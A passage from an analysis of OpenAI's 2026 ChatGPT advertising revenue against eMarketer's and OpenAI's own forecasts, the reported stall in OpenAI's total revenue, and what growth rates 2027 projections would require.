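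On the monthly estimate above, OpenAI's advertising revenue for 2026 passed eMarketer's forecast of $250 million in the second half of September. eMarketer may have meant American revenue only, in which case it was comparing a national forecast with a worldwide target. But American revenue would be as low as $250 million only if the United States provided less than a third of the year's total. That is unlikely, because it was the only country with ads for at least the first two months and most of the others joined in late August.

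eMarketer had little to work with in July, because the last run rate OpenAI had published was the $100 million from March. The interpolated pace on 21 July, when TechSpot covered the forecast, was already close to $600 million. Had sales stopped growing that day, OpenAI would still have earned about $350 million in 2026.

If OpenAI earned the estimated $0.8 billion, its projection was about three times too high and eMarketer's forecast was about three times too low. In dollars, OpenAI's error was much larger, at $1.7 billion compared with eMarketer's $0.55 billion. eMarketer's main question was whether OpenAI would hit its target, and it correctly predicted that OpenAI would not. Its analyst Nate Elliot said after the August announcement that OpenAI had grown the business "with amazing speed" but that reaching $2.5 billion would be "all but impossible". OpenAI would have needed an average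 run rate of almost $7 billion for the remaining four months, and it had only just reached $1 billion.

The eMarketer forecast of $5.41 billion for 2030 now looks too low as well. If the United States provided 60% of the $2 billion pre-holiday pace, which is a guess, American advertisers were spending at a rate of $1.2 billion a year on ChatGPT alone. That rate would have to double only a little more than twice in four years to exceed eMarketer's forecast, but more than five times to reach OpenAI's $45 billion. Actual revenue could easily end up between the two forecasts and far from both.

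### OpenAI's total revenue stalls

While advertising was growing, the rest of OpenAI's business seems to have stopped growing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early December that the company's total run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before. According to Forlini, that was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies OpenAI had expected around $62 billion. The newspaper's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Landymore added that existing customers had not increased their spending, after growth of 50% between the second and third quarters.

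OpenAI told *Fortune* that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Both statements can be true even if total revenue then stalled, as reported. The third quarter ended in September, before the stall. Advertising grew during the two months of the stall, from a pace of perhaps $1.3 billion to between $2 billion and $3 billion, but that is still only 4% to 6% of the total. If the total stayed flat while ads added around $1 billion, OpenAI's other revenue may have fallen slightly.

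OpenAI's total sales grew in 2026 despite the stall. EconoTimes reported that the company projects about $35 billion of revenue for the full year. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first, according to SiliconANGLE. Growth of 50% would bring the third quarter to about $10 billion, and a fourth quarter at an annual pace of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion. The four quarters would then total about $35 billion, in line with the projection. Advertising would be a little over 2% of that, compared with 7% if OpenAI had met its advertising projection.

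Slower growth elsewhere increases the pressure on advertising. Landymore reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a year of ChatGPT ad revenue would cover less than a week of losses. On 6 December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. Showing more ads is one of the quickest ways to raise revenue, but neglecting user growth now would make it harder to reach the tripled audience that the projection assumes for 2030.

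### The step to 2027

To earn the $11 billion it projected for 2027, OpenAI would need an average run rate 5.5 times the $2 billion it had before the holidays, or 3.7 times the $3 billion it had after Cyber Monday. Starting from $2 billion in January, the run rate would have to reach $20 billion by December if it rose by the same amount every month, or about $33 billion if it rose by the same percentage.

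The next table shows what OpenAI would earn in 2027 under three growth rates, depending on its pace in January.

| Growth during 2027 | Revenue from a $2 billion start | Revenue from a $3 billion start |
|---|---|---|
| $0.36 billion a month, as in autumn 2026 | $4.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 14% a month, half the autumn rate | $4.9 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 28% a month, the full autumn rate | $12.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

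Judged only by recent growth, the projection is therefore not absurd. If the pace kept rising by 28% a month, OpenAI would beat the projection. Starting from $2 billion, it could still reach it with growth of 26% a month. But it would have to sustain that growth for a whole year, and its monthly growth had already halved between the summer and the autumn. January is also usually a weak month for advertising, so the lower starting point is safer.

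Much of the growth in 2026 came from steps that OpenAI cannot repeat on the same scale. It has already launched ads in the United States, most of Europe, Japan and several other large advertising markets, and it has opened ad buying to small businesses. These changes will continue to raise revenue in 2027, since European ads will run for twelve months instead of four and new advertisers may spend more once they know what works. After that, growth will have to come mainly from showing more ads or earning more from each one.

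Compared with Google and Meta at a similar size, OpenAI is still doing well. If its advertising revenue stayed at a pace of $2 billion a year throughout 2027, it would earn 2.5 times the 2026 estimate. Meta's advertising revenue also grew to about 2.5 times its previous level in the year after it earned $0.76 billion. With any reasonable growth, OpenAI should pass $2.5 billion in 2027, a year later than it told investors.

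To reach $11 billion in 2027, OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to grow almost 14-fold in one year. Even sixfold growth, like Google's in 2002, would bring it to just under $5 billion. If OpenAI keeps its 2030 target, the shortfall in 2026 also raises the annual growth it needs from 2026 to 2030 from 151% to about 234%.
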